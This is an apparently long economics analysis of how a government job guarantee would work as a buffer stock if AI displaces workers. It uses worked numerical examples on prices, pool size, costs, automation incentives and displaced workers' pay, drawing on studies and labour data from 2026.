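A job guarantee's pool of workers restrains pay because employers might hire from it. Ruth's old agency replaced its translators with a program. If running the program costs $2 for what used to be an hour of her work, no translator can ask for $40, whether or not the pool is full of translators. The cost of the program, rather than the pool, now keeps pay down in her occupation.

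Software can't do an electrician's work, and having former translators in guaranteed jobs gives electricians no reason to ask for lower pay. Automation could therefore put many people in guaranteed jobs while pay rises rapidly in a few trades. Raising taxes would eventually slow those pay rises, but it would also cut spending on everything else.

Automation could also raise the cost of losing a job. Kriesler and colleagues kept the chance of losing a job to changes in the economy the same with and without a guarantee, but AI could raise that chance and lengthen the wait for the next job. If both doubled, a worker with a guaranteed wage of $1,000 would again stand to lose $2,080, as in the last row of the table, without any action by the government. The critics' worry that a guarantee would embolden workers would then matter much less. Pay would stay moderate because people feared losing their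 jobs to software, although the designers of the guarantee had hoped not to rely on that kind of fear.

### A dollar that always buys the same work

MMT economists have an answer to the falling labour share, which is that the guaranteed wage was never meant to stabilise the price of goods. Under Mosler's labour standard, money keeps its value if it continues to buy the same amount of work, and Tcherneva still counts tying the currency to "a concrete hour of productive labor" among the guarantee's functions. If machines make goods cheaper while the guaranteed wage stays the same, everyone on a fixed wage can buy more.

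Whether goods get cheaper depends on who receives the gains from automation. The price of a product equals hourly pay divided by output per hour and by the labour share, which is the fraction of the price that workers receive. Suppose the guarantee holds average pay at $30 an hour, an hour's work now produces one basket of goods, and the labour share is 60 per cent. The basket then costs $50.

| Baskets produced per hour | Labour share | Price of a basket | Baskets that an hour's pay buys |
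|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | $50 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 20% | $75 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 20% | $50 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 20% | $25 | 1.2 |

If workers' share of income falls from 60 to 20 per cent, output per hour has to triple before they are as well off as they were. If output per hour rises by less, prices go up even though pay hasn't changed. The MMT answer holds when productivity gains are large and reach consumers, but not when they are modest and go mostly to the owners of machines.

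Some things may not get cheaper at all. *Artificial Intelligence* (Wray, 2026), a sceptical survey of the AI boom, cites forecasts that data centres may require 57 gigawatts of power between 2025 and 2028, more than five times what New York City uses. Their direct water use could rise from 60 billion litres in 2022 to between 150 and 275 billion in 2028. Nvidia makes about 94 per cent of the chips, which gives it wide freedom to set prices. Land is the extreme case, because robots cannot make more of it.

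Wray also reports that American households paid 25 per cent more for electricity in 2024 than in 2020, while data centres received discounts. But American consumer prices overall rose by about 21 per cent over the same years, so most of that increase matched general inflation. The forecasts give more reason for concern than the price rises so far.

A shortage of this kind can cancel the benefit of cheap goods. Suppose someone in the pool earns $600 a week and spends $300 on things that AI helps to produce and $300 on rent and power. If the AI-produced things halve in price and rent and power rise by half, the weekly bill is $150 plus $450, still $600. The guaranteed wage and this person's standard of living have both stayed the same, though the economy may be producing twice as much.

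Advocates don't expect the wage to deal with such prices. Mejia and Albrecht note that MMT writers generally treat the guarantee as a remedy for wage pressure and excess demand, and propose regulation, price controls and measures against bottlenecks for other causes of inflation. Tcherneva argues that a base wage won't bring down the cost of health care, housing or childcare, and would have people in guaranteed jobs provide such services directly. Direct provision is promising for childcare and elderly care, where wages are most of the cost, so a government that sets the wage has a good deal of control over the price. It would do less for rents in a crowded city, where much of the cost is land.

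### Who would buy what the robots make

Prices depend on spending as well as costs, and automation may take away the wages that most people spend. Wray considers the extreme case using Kalecki's equation for where profits come from. Suppose firms that make consumer goods pay $60 in wages and firms that make machines pay $20. If workers spend everything they earn on consumer goods, those goods bring in $80. The firms that make them paid $60 in wages, so they keep $20, which equals the machine makers' wage bill.

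The Cambridge economist Joan Robinson asked what would happen if robots made both the consumer goods and the robots themselves. Nobody would earn a wage, so owners could no longer profit from selling consumer goods to wage earners. Wray concludes that they could profit only from one another's consumption, unless the government ran a deficit or the country ran a trade surplus. He offers this as an objection to people who promise abundance under capitalism, and expects much more modest effects himself.

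Wray's argument leaves out the profits that come from investment. When one company buys robots from another, the seller has income even though nobody earned a wage making them. An economy in which rich owners trade with one another could keep going for some time. Wray's underlying point still holds, because everyone without robots would have nothing to spend.

Wray considers filling the gap with government spending on a basic income, but job guarantee wages would fill it equally well. They would also change how the guaranteed wage anchors prices. Suppose robots make everything and 10 million people are in the pool at $15 an hour, or $31,200 a year each. They spend all of it, $312 billion, and the owners spend nothing. If the robots make 6.24 billion baskets of goods and all of them are sold, a basket costs $50. If the pool doubles while output stays the same, the price doubles to $100, although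 the guaranteed wage hasn't changed.

The price level in this economy depends as much on how many people the government employs as on what it pays them. Mitchell's remedy for inflation was to move people out of ordinary jobs and into the pool, which is impossible here because nobody has an ordinary job. The government could instead hold prices down by taxing the pool's wages, though that would amount to cutting them. Robots could also make more goods, until chips, power or land ran short.

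### An AI boom in a model of the whole economy

Fornaro and Wolf study a much milder version of the same problem. Workers in their model spend all their pay, while the owners of capital save much of their income. AI raises the share of tasks that machines do from 40 to 43 per cent, which also raises the share of income that goes to owners. Fornaro and Wolf chose these figures so that the economy could eventually produce 10 per cent more.

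If the central bank leaves the real interest rate alone, the economy produces about 7 per cent less. Income moves from people who spend it to people who save it, so sales fall and firms lay off workers. Each firm saves money by automating, but when many firms do so, they reduce demand for their own products.

The central bank can prevent this by cutting interest rates once demand weakens, but keeping everyone in ordinary work pushes inflation up at first. Kevin Warsh, then in line to lead the US Federal Reserve, had argued that AI would hold prices down by raising productivity. Fornaro and Wolf find that AI does so only later, and only mildly. Firms immediately need fewer workers, so real wages have to drop for everyone to keep an ordinary job, and because money wages hardly fall, prices have to rise. In the first year workers' share of income falls from 60 to 58.5 per cent, which means prices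 rise 2.6 per cent if pay and output per hour are unchanged. Prices rise most with technologies that replace people without raising output much. Later, demand may be so weak that the central bank can't cut interest rates far enough.

Fornaro and Wolf propose subsidising wages, or cutting the taxes on them, at the owners' expense. This lowers firms' costs, which restrains prices in the early years, and raises workers' spending, which supports demand later. When the economy is already at full employment, it also crowds out some investment. They stress that they are not forecasting a slump. They also leave out AI that speeds up scientific discovery or makes workers more valuable, either of which would improve the outlook.

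The model does not include a job guarantee, but the likely effects of one are fairly clear. It would support spending in the later years, when interest rates may be of no further use, because laid-off workers would still be earning. It would not help with the early inflation as a subsidy does, because it would leave private firms' labour costs unchanged or raise them. But it would change the central bank's choice in those early years, because keeping prices steady would move people into jobs at the guaranteed wage rather than put them out of work, as it would today.

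## What happens when demand for labour falls and does not recover

A job guarantee could support spending when AI replaces workers, but it works as a buffer only if private employers eventually want those workers back. By late 2026 AI had displaced some people in the United States, and economists disagreed about how many.

### Displacement by late 2026

The national figures show little sign of a lasting fall in demand for labour. American unemployment was 4 per cent in November, although payrolls fell by 6,000 when forecasters had expected a rise of 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

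The simplest measure of displacement is the number of layoffs that companies blame on AI. Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. The count leaves out jobs that firms never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. It may also include ordinary layoffs that firms would rather blame on AI.

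Monthly counts of job cuts attributed to AI are erratic. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 in May and 1,265 in October. In November, companies attributed 28 per cent of 75,321 announced cuts to AI, or about 21,000, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Firms probably didn't automate thirty times as much work in May as in October, so the count mostly reflects what companies announce rather than how much work they automate.

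Total layoffs are also inconclusive. Employers announced 692,510 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, 41 per cent fewer than a year earlier (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). But more than half of that drop came from government, which had announced nearly 300,000 cuts in the same months of 2025.

Goldman's model put the net loss from AI at about 11,000 jobs a month in June. The bank also estimated that construction linked to data centres employed 319,000 more people than expected from the normal trend. AI may therefore have created more jobs than it has removed so far, but the construction jobs will last only until the data centres are built.

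The strongest evidence of displacement is in hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed ADP payroll records in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the others. The exposed group is therefore 19 per cent smaller than if it had kept pace. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Most of the difference comes from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

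Brynjolfsson and his co-authors don't claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they take education into account, part of it appeared before AI tools were widely used, and national surveys show a smaller gap.

*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) compares young workers with older ones, in exposed jobs and in other jobs, and its estimates depend heavily on the data and the method. In administrative records, the relative decline for young workers in exposed industries was about 16 per cent. In a monthly household survey, the relative decline in exposed occupations was about 12 per cent, but it fell to 2 per cent when every combination of occupation, state and month counted equally, however few people it contained.

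The same calculation on the administrative records gives a decline of 15 per cent around the 2001 recession and 18 per cent around the 2008–09 recession, long before generative AI. In those recessions, though, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs, and this time they apparently haven't. Meng and Chen conclude that they can't attribute the decline to AI from these data.

A 23-year-old whom no firm has hired does not appear in layoff figures. She usually can't claim unemployment insurance, because she has no earnings record. A job guarantee would employ her regardless of why she was out of work.

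### Waiting for a recession

Goldman expects AI to displace many more workers later. Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026) describes a forecast by Goldman economist Joseph Briggs in which AI raises productivity by 15 per cent and displaces up to 9 per cent of workers. Slower hiring would reduce employment by another 3 per cent. Briggs had earlier estimated that AI would displace about 15 million workers over a decade.

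Briggs also found that firms tend to delay such layoffs until downturns. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady in expansions but dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never returned to its earlier level. In 25 occupations that technology had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 per cent over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose.

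If AI follows this pattern, Tom the kitchen fitter and Ruth the translator will enter the pool of guaranteed workers in the same months. To the government, this will look like an ordinary recession. It will learn how many of the new workers are like Ruth only when the economy recovers and those workers stay in the pool. The grain board's manager had the same trouble telling a run of good harvests from a lasting loss of customers.

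A job guarantee might also reduce this kind of displacement by supporting spending and so making recessions milder. But if firms are only waiting for a convenient moment to automate, a milder recession would probably delay the layoffs rather than prevent them.

### Four scenarios

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, use four scenarios to illustrate how AI might affect the US federal budget, but do not assign them probabilities. Each scenario starts from the Congressional Budget Office's projections, in which total factor productivity (the output that businesses get from given amounts of labour and capital) grows by 1.1 per cent a year.

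| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Fewer workers | Who gets the extra income | GDP after 30 years | Federal debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 16% higher | 39 points of GDP lower |
| 2. Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | 16% higher | 49 points lower |
| 3. Jobs disappear and others emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | The richest fifth | 16% higher | About 49 points lower |
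| 4. Permanent displacement | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 35% higher | 49 points lower |

In the third scenario, new jobs appear, but the people who lost the old ones struggle to find work that matches their skills. Over a decade, unemployment rises by one percentage point and labour force participation, the share of adults who work or look for work, falls by the same amount. Dynan and colleagues estimate that this would affect 3 million people at any given time. For comparison, competition from China eliminated 1.5 to 2 million US manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007.

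In the fourth scenario, unemployment rises by two points and participation falls by four over three decades. GDP still grows faster because machines make up for the missing labour. The United States has about 275 million adults, so a four-point fall in participation is about 11 million people. A two-point rise in unemployment, in a labour force of 170 million, adds about 3 million. The total is about 14 million, though not all of them would want a job.

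One of the three kinds of help that Dynan and colleagues consider for the third scenario is unemployment insurance, which already exists and doesn't require officials to decide whether AI caused a layoff. But it generally pays about half the old wage for 26 weeks, which may be too short for someone who has to change occupation. Paying it for longer would make looking for work less urgent.

Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who take a worse job. Until 2022, a federal scheme for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade paid those aged 50 and over half of the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Someone whose pay fell from $40 an hour to $26 would have received $7 an hour. Dynan and colleagues cite evidence that the scheme raised employment, but wage insurance pays nothing to people who can't find a job.

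The United States spends less than a fifth as much of its GDP on training as other advanced economies do on average, and its training has a mixed record. Programmes that screen applicants and prepare them for industries with vacancies nearby have produced large, lasting gains in earnings.

All three kinds of help depend on private employers hiring somewhere. Dynan and colleagues suggest public jobs only in their fourth scenario, where they no longer assume such hiring. They also suggest encouraging people to retire earlier or work shorter weeks, which would leave more of the remaining jobs for others. If robots and AI did almost all paid work, 39 per cent of the 12,000 Americans in a survey they cite would prefer a guaranteed jobs programme, and 31 per cent would prefer a monthly cash payment to every adult.

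### How large the pool would get

When entries are steady, the number of people in the pool equals monthly entries times the average number of months they stay. If 100,000 people enter every month and each stays for six months, the pool consists of everyone who entered in the last six months, or 600,000 people. If each stays for five years, the pool is 6 million people.

| People entering each month | Average stay of 6 months | Average stay of 2 years | Average stay of 5 years | Nobody leaves for 10 years |
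|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 (Goldman's estimate of the net loss in June 2026) | 66,000 | 264,000 | 660,000 | 1.3 million |
| 100,000 | 600,000 | 2.4 million | 6 million | 12 million |
| 125,000 (15 million displaced over a decade) | 750,000 | 3 million | 7.5 million | 15 million |

At the pace of displacement measured in 2026, AI would add little to enrolment in a job guarantee. Tcherneva's 2018 plan projected 11 to 16 million participants at launch, not counting anyone displaced by AI.

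A small change in the average stay has a large effect on the size of the pool. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that displaced workers take about five weeks longer to find a new job. With 100,000 people entering each month, an extra five weeks adds about 115,000 people to the pool.

A small share of entrants can come to fill most of the places in a job guarantee if they stay for years. Suppose 100,000 people enter each month, of whom 90,000 leave after three months and 10,000 stay for ten years. After ten years, the first group fills 270,000 places and the second fills 1.2 million, about four in five of the total.

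Dynan and colleagues cite the 1930s as a precedent, writing that the Works Progress Administration and the Civilian Conservation Corps, which sent young men to work on public land, each employed about 3 million people. For the Corps, that figure counts everyone who took part over nine years, and it never had more than about half a million at once.

If 100,000 people enter the job guarantee each month, at an average age of 45, and stay until they retire at 65, the pool grows by about 1.2 million people a year for roughly twenty years. It then levels off at about 24 million, or one American worker in seven.

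### What ten million jobs would cost

A pool of 10 million workers matches the fourth scenario. At $25 an hour for 2,080 hours a year, each earns $52,000, and wages alone cost $520 billion a year. That is 1.6 per cent of American GDP, which Lichtenberg's figures imply is about $33 trillion.

In the fourth scenario, the economy after three decades is 35 per cent larger than it would have been without AI. Today's economy, scaled up by that much, would produce about $45 trillion a year, and the wages would be 1.2 per cent of that. The extra output, nearly $12 trillion a year, would be more than twenty times the wages.

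Materials, supervisors and benefits would add to the bill. If they doubled it, as Sawyer thought they might, the total would be about 3 per cent of current GDP. But the government would also spend less on other benefits and collect some tax from the workers.

The owners of the machines would receive the extra income, and the government would have to tax or borrow it. Dynan and colleagues assume that capital income in the fourth scenario pays 15 per cent in federal tax. At that rate, the extra $12 trillion would raise about $1.7 trillion a year, three times the wages of the pool. But even without AI, they expect federal debt to grow from 101 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 175 per cent three decades later, so much of the new revenue would go towards reducing the existing deficit.

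If the pool grows steadily to 10 million over those thirty years and its pay keeps up with the growth expected without AI, the wages would add about 19 points of GDP to the debt before interest. That would offset roughly two-fifths of the 49-point improvement in the scenario.

MMT economists would object that what matters is whether the economy can produce what these workers would buy, not debt. In this scenario it easily could, because machines have more than replaced the lost labour. Dynan and colleagues share Fornaro and Wolf's worry that the owners' saving could leave demand short of supply. If so, paying 10 million people who spend most of their wages would be less likely to raise prices. The programme is affordable in the fourth scenario, and the dispute would be over who pays for it.

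The job guarantee would be harder to fund if AI displaced workers without raising GDP. Wages for ten million people in the pool would then cost the full 1.6 per cent of GDP, and there would be no new income to tax.

### A pool that only grows

The Australian wool stockpile failed partly because nobody could use the wool while it sat in the warehouse. It also cost more to hold every year, and it depressed the market after the scheme ended. Unlike stored wool, workers in a pool that never shrinks can look after people or repair buildings. But if displacement continues, the pool also costs more every year. If it grows by 1.2 million people a year, its annual wage bill rises by $62 billion each year.

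A job guarantee pool that never drains is no longer a buffer stock, and it no longer has much stabilising effect. In Townsend's model, the government fails because chance eventually empties its store. The job guarantee pool instead fills because demand for labour has fallen, and it stays full. Employers want little of the labour it offers.

Whether the scheme has failed altogether depends on the value of the work. A government could ask whether voters would pay for the same services if there were no unemployment to relieve. If they would pay for 2 million people to help the elderly at home, the pool has become part of the public sector, and its size is no more a sign of failure than the number of teachers. If they wouldn't, the guarantee is income support that requires attendance, and it would be cheaper to give people the money without requiring work, since no supervisors would be needed.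 Some participants would still prefer the job. Dynan and colleagues cite an experiment in a refugee camp in which employment improved well-being more than cash alone, and two-thirds of those employed were willing to go on working for a time without pay.

The guaranteed wage may also keep some workers in the pool permanently. The grain board faced a lasting surplus only because it kept its price too high after buyers switched to a substitute. Similarly, some displaced workers would find private jobs at $18 an hour if the government did not offer $25. This is a reason to monitor the wage level, though few voters would call a scheme a failure for keeping people out of $18 jobs.

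### Temporary jobs or permanent services

Mitchell designed the job guarantee for a pool of workers that grows and shrinks, so the jobs had to be useful but dispensable, and he warned against relying on the scheme for essential services.

Tcherneva started from the same idea in 1996 but has since moved away from it. Her view began to change because of Argentina's Plan Jefes, a jobs programme modelled partly on American proposals for an employer of last resort, and similar schemes elsewhere. She concluded that such programmes suffered mainly because governments underfunded them and planned from the start to close them. She argues that a successful programme needs permanent institutions and steady funding, as schools and the post office do.

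Her case also rests on labour market problems that outlast recessions. American unemployment jumps in recessions and then slowly comes down, but in some countries unemployment stays high even when the economy grows, and insecure work persists everywhere, whether the economy is growing or shrinking. A scheme that only smooths the business cycle does not address either problem. She lists AI "displacing entire sectors" among the pressures on working families that will not go away.

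Tcherneva used to say that the guarantee should be as small as possible, a temporary stop for workers alongside a well-funded public sector. She now rejects that formula because she thinks the American public sector is no longer well funded. The Food and Drug Administration, for instance, has 433 inspectors for more than 220,000 food facilities, as well as drug and device makers. She wants the guarantee first to fill gaps like this at every skill level, with suitable training and pay, and then to find useful work for anyone else who asks. She still calls the guarantee a buffer, but she now partly means a buffer between workers and employers who pay poverty wages.

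The two designs conflict because the buffer works better the sooner workers leave, while the services they staff run better the longer they stay. If a nursing home has 100 staff from the pool and they stay for six months on average, it has to recruit 200 people a year, and the residents keep meeting strangers. If they stay for five years, it recruits 20 a year.

Another difficulty is that permanent services need a steady number of workers, while the number of applicants changes with the economy. A county that needs 300 care workers might get 200 applicants in a boom and 900 in a slump. In the boom, it has to raise pay or close beds, and if it raises pay, the guaranteed wage no longer sets a fixed price for labour. In the slump, it still has to find other work for 600 people. Permanent services can therefore take over part of a job guarantee, but they can't replace it, because under a guarantee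 everyone who applies gets a job.

Lasting displacement eases the conflict. Ruth is unlikely to get her old job back, so a nursing home can plan on keeping her. In the example, long-stayers fill four-fifths of the places, so the stable core that Mitchell and Wray proposed could be about that large. But the government would have to guess the core's size before a recovery showed who was staying, and cutting permanent posts later would be hard.

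Dynan and colleagues suggest that public jobs in the fourth scenario would have to expand without much training or equipment, give workers a sense of purpose, and displace few private jobs that produce the same thing. They rule out traditional public works, because construction now depends far more on skilled labour and machinery than it did in the 1930s. That counts against the public housing that Tcherneva wants the programme to build. Care for children and the elderly meets the conditions more easily, because many types of care need few specific skills and many people who will want help in old age won't be able to afford it privately. Dynan and colleagues expect machines to take over some care work too, but believe people will still want human carers.

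### Whether the wage floor speeds up automation

Wool mills switched to synthetic fibre when the Australian Wool Corporation set its floor price too high. A guaranteed wage could similarly lead employers to replace workers with machines, because private firms would have to match it or lose their staff.

Suppose a warehouse pays a packer $16 an hour, and a machine can do the same work for $40 an hour. If the machine's cost falls by 20 per cent a year, it drops below $16 after a little more than four years. If a job guarantee pays $25 an hour, the warehouse has to pay at least that much, and the machine becomes cheaper after a little more than two years. The guarantee therefore brings the loss of this job forward by two years.

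Unlike the wool growers, the packer doesn't suffer from this, because the guaranteed job pays $25 an hour, more than the old one. The cost falls on others. When the warehouse switches, the machine uses resources worth about $25 an hour to do what the packer was already doing, so the country comes out ahead only if the packer's new work is worth more than that. A year later the machine costs about $20 an hour, and the new work only has to be worth more than $20.

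The floor speeds up automation only where a machine costs more than the market wage but less than the guaranteed wage. It did not cause Ruth's layoff, because a program that does an hour of translation for $2 would have replaced her at almost any wage. Goldman sees AI reducing employment in occupations such as marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Most of these pay more than $25 an hour, except customer service, where much of the work pays less. A guaranteed wage would therefore have done little to speed up the displacement measured so far, but it could do more if cheap robots reach warehouses, kitchens and shops.

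Tcherneva's version would have a stronger effect than Mitchell's, because private employers would have to compete with its benefits as well as its wage. Few firms would have to raise pay to match Mitchell's proposed minimum wage.

A government could offset some of the effect through taxes. Dynan and colleagues cite research finding that the US tax code favours spending on machines over spending on workers, and estimate that abolishing payroll taxes would cut the cost of employing people by roughly 15 per cent. In the warehouse example, that would lower the cost of the packer from $25 to about $21 an hour and delay the switch to the machine by about nine months. But payroll taxes pay for Social Security and Medicare, so the government would have to fund those programmes in some other way.

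### If new work appears

The number of workers in the job guarantee might still fall. Tawil describes economists and technologists who expect AI to create many new kinds of work, as earlier technologies did. They argue that higher productivity makes people richer, and that richer people buy more of the things they want humans to provide. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found some early support for this view. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people use AI mainly to assist their own work, particularly among experienced workers.

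How quickly new work appears matters more than whether it eventually appears. Suppose 100,000 people enter the job guarantee pool each month and 1 per cent of its members leave for private jobs. The average stay is then 100 months, and the pool settles at 10 million people. It settles at 5 million if 2 per cent leave each month and at 2 million if 5 per cent do. If displacement then stopped, the pool would halve in just under six years at the 1 per cent rate and in just under three years at 2 per cent.

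A job guarantee may slow workers' move to other jobs. Dynan and colleagues cite a study in which unemployed people searched harder and accepted lower pay when their benefits were about to run out. A guaranteed job has no such deadline. But employers prefer applicants who are already working, which helps people in guaranteed jobs get hired elsewhere.

A pool that looks permanent can also disappear. American unemployment exceeded 14 per cent in every year from 1931 to 1940, and by then an observer could reasonably have concluded that demand for labour would never recover. War production then absorbed the unemployed, and the government closed the Works Progress Administration in 1943.

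The experience of regions that lost factories to Chinese competition is less encouraging. Dynan and colleagues cite research showing that total employment in those regions generally recovered in full, but almost entirely because new people entered the local labour market. Very few of the workers who had lost their jobs went back to work there. Those workers had no guaranteed job to keep them in practice, so people in a pool might do better. If they did not, the new jobs would go mostly to others, and Ruth would stay in the pool until she retired.

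## Whether displaced workers would take the jobs: skills and pay

Estimates of the pool's size assume that displaced workers would accept a guaranteed job. A translator who had earned $40 an hour might not want one at $25. Workers' skills also vary far more than the quality of grain or even wool in a commodity buffer stock, so some of those who joined would be unable to do the work employers wanted.

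### Whom AI has affected so far

The clearest differences in employment are by age. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Employment in AI-exposed occupations fell among 22- to 25-year-olds but grew by about 10 per cent among people aged 35 to 49. Base pay changed little.

The gap in young workers' employment growth between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI is 18 percentage points, but it falls to 9 after adjusting for how many graduates each occupation employs. The effect also differs between countries. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites Danish research in which AI adoption was not the main cause of falling employment among people early in their careers.

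Layoffs have affected a different group, people with bachelor's degrees in the jobs most exposed to AI. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations. But monthly claims from this group rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Overhiring by technology firms during the pandemic probably explains much of the early rise, but less of what remained three years later.

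Anthropic ranks occupations by their exposure to AI, measured by how much of their work people already hand to its Claude models. Computer programmers rank first, with 75 per cent of their tasks covered, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry clerks have 67 per cent of their tasks covered. About 30 per cent of American workers, including cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics, have no measurable exposure. Workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47 per cent more on average than the unexposed group and were almost four times as likely to have a postgraduate degree.

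Pay varies widely around that average. Programmers typically earn nearly $50 an hour and customer service representatives about $20. Equitable Growth, a Washington research group, found only a slight link between overall exposure to AI and pay. CSIS's *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* predicts that most of the pressure will fall on mid-level office workers such as paralegals and insurance adjusters, and reports that roughly 20 million Americans work in the office and business occupations that Goldman considers most exposed.

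Some workers may lose pay without losing their jobs. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations and found weaker real wage growth where people use AI most, but no effect on employment. The lowest-paid quarter did worst, while top earners showed no significant change. This conflicts with the payroll records, in which employment changed but base pay didn't. The payroll evidence deserves more weight because Edlich and Slok work for an investment firm, Apollo, and have only about three years of data since ChatGPT's release.

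Women are more likely than men to hold the jobs most exposed to AI. *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026) reports that men's employment in those occupations has also grown faster than women's, mainly because of workers without a bachelor's degree. Women without degrees who work in offices and call centres may therefore be among the most likely to need a guaranteed job.

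### Which skills lose their value

Autor and Thompson explain why the same kind of automation can raise pay in one occupation and lower it in another. Every job mixes tasks that need special training with tasks that most workers could do. Accounting software took over filing and arithmetic and left clerks with the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so over about forty years accounting clerks' wages rose 39 per cent while their numbers fell 32 per cent.

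Scanners and stock systems took over inventory clerks' tracking and pricing, which had required training, and left them the counting and shelving, which many more people could do. Employment of clerks rose by 175 per cent and their wages fell by 13 per cent.

Autor and Thompson studied 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. They judged how much expertise a task required by how specialised the words in its description were. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations), its pay rose by about 18 per cent and its employment tended to fall.

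AI could send people to a job guarantee by eliminating their jobs or by lowering their pay. An accounting clerk who can't do the harder reconciliations loses her job. An inventory clerk keeps his, but his pay may fall until he prefers the guaranteed wage. Neither worker would do much to hold down the pay of the accounting clerks still in demand.

AI can have both effects within one profession. It frees senior software engineers from routine code to concentrate on design, but writing routine code was the main thing junior engineers had to offer. Autor and Thompson predict lower pay for beginners and possibly more of them, since people with less training could do the work. So far, the payroll data for young workers in exposed occupations show nearly the reverse, with fewer jobs and little change in pay. Wages may adjust later, or AI may be doing the beginners' work instead of making it easier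 for others to do.

New kinds of expertise will appear, but Autor and Thompson warn that they usually benefit people other than the displaced workers. Few of the factory workers who lost their jobs to machines became computer programmers.

### The pay gap

A full-time job at a guaranteed $25 an hour pays $52,000 a year, half of what a worker who earned $104,000 used to make. California's unemployment insurance also pays half of a worker's old earnings, but only up to $450 a week and for at most 26 weeks.

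| Old hourly pay | Old yearly pay | Share that a $25 guaranteed job replaces | Share that California's benefit replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $41,600 | 125% | 50% |
| $30 | $62,400 | 83% | 38% |
| $40 | $83,200 | 63% | 28% |
| $50 | $104,000 | 50% | 23% |

A job guarantee paying $25 an hour would give a customer service representative on $20 an hour a raise. A programmer on $50 an hour would struggle to keep her house, because a mortgage of $2,500 a month would go from 29 per cent of her $104,000 salary to 58 per cent of the $52,000 she would earn in the guaranteed job.

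### Waiting for the old job

As Mitchell expected, some skilled workers would live on their redundancy pay instead of joining the pool. He called this "wait unemployment", and his model relies on it. The model has a well-paid sector and a low-paid sector where the government sets the wage through the guarantee. In the well-paid sector, people waiting for work help keep pay claims down. Ordinary unemployment therefore still restrains skilled pay, though advocates present the pool as a replacement for unemployment.

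Whether a displaced worker gains by searching full-time instead of taking a guaranteed job depends on the job she eventually finds. Suppose a Californian programmer loses a job that paid $2,000 a week. If she searches full-time for 26 weeks, she collects $11,700 in unemployment benefits, $14,300 less than the $26,000 a guaranteed job would have paid. Each week sooner that she returns to her old pay is worth $1,000, the difference between $2,000 and the guaranteed $1,000. She therefore comes out ahead if searching full-time gets her back to her old pay more than 14 weeks sooner than searching while working in the guaranteed job.

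If the best job she can hope for pays $1,400 a week, getting it a week sooner is worth only $400, so waiting is worthwhile only if it gets her that job almost 36 weeks sooner than taking the guaranteed job would. Once her benefit runs out, each further week of waiting costs her $1,000 instead of $550. Stigma, however, is a reason to wait. If a guaranteed job on her record cut her later pay by 5 per cent, or $100 a week, then in less than three years she would lose the $14,300 she had gained by taking it.

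A worker like Tom, whose trade will revive, has good reason to wait. Ruth has little reason to wait, since no agency is hiring translators, but she may take months to accept that. Lichtenberg reports Goldman's finding that people displaced from AI-exposed jobs since 2025 were about 10 percentage points more likely than other displaced workers to be unemployed a year later. Many of them would presumably take a guaranteed job only after their savings had run down. They would spend less until then, so the guarantee would support the economy later and more weakly than its designers intended.

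Most displaced workers would not need a guaranteed job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) covers 3.3 million Americans who lost jobs they had held for at least three years, for any reason, between 2023 and 2025. By January 2026, 66 per cent were working again, 18 per cent were unemployed and 16 per cent had stopped looking. The unemployed, about 600,000, would be the most likely to accept a guaranteed job. Others would come from the half-million who had stopped looking, and from people whose new jobs paid less than the guaranteed wage.

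### Lasting losses of pay

Displaced workers who find new jobs often earn less than they used to. In that survey, about 49 per cent of those who moved from one full-time job to another earned at least as much as before, down from 62 per cent two years earlier.

Goldman's economists used four decades of records to compare people who lost jobs to technology with other workers. KTVZ, an Oregon television station, reports that those displaced by technology took a month longer to find work and accepted an immediate real pay cut of more than 3 per cent, while others who lost jobs took almost no pay cut. Ten years later, the technology-displaced workers' real earnings trailed those of other workers by 10 percentage points. Younger, college-educated and urban workers in the group lost about half as much over the decade as the rest.

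On Ruth's old salary of $83,200, a 10 per cent loss is about $8,300 a year, whereas moving permanently to the guaranteed wage would cost her $31,200 a year. Unless AI does far more damage than earlier technologies, the typical displaced worker can eventually earn much more than the guaranteed wage, and would be right to treat a guaranteed job as temporary. But people who never return to steady work would be the most likely to stay in the pool, and averages are a poor guide to their prospects.

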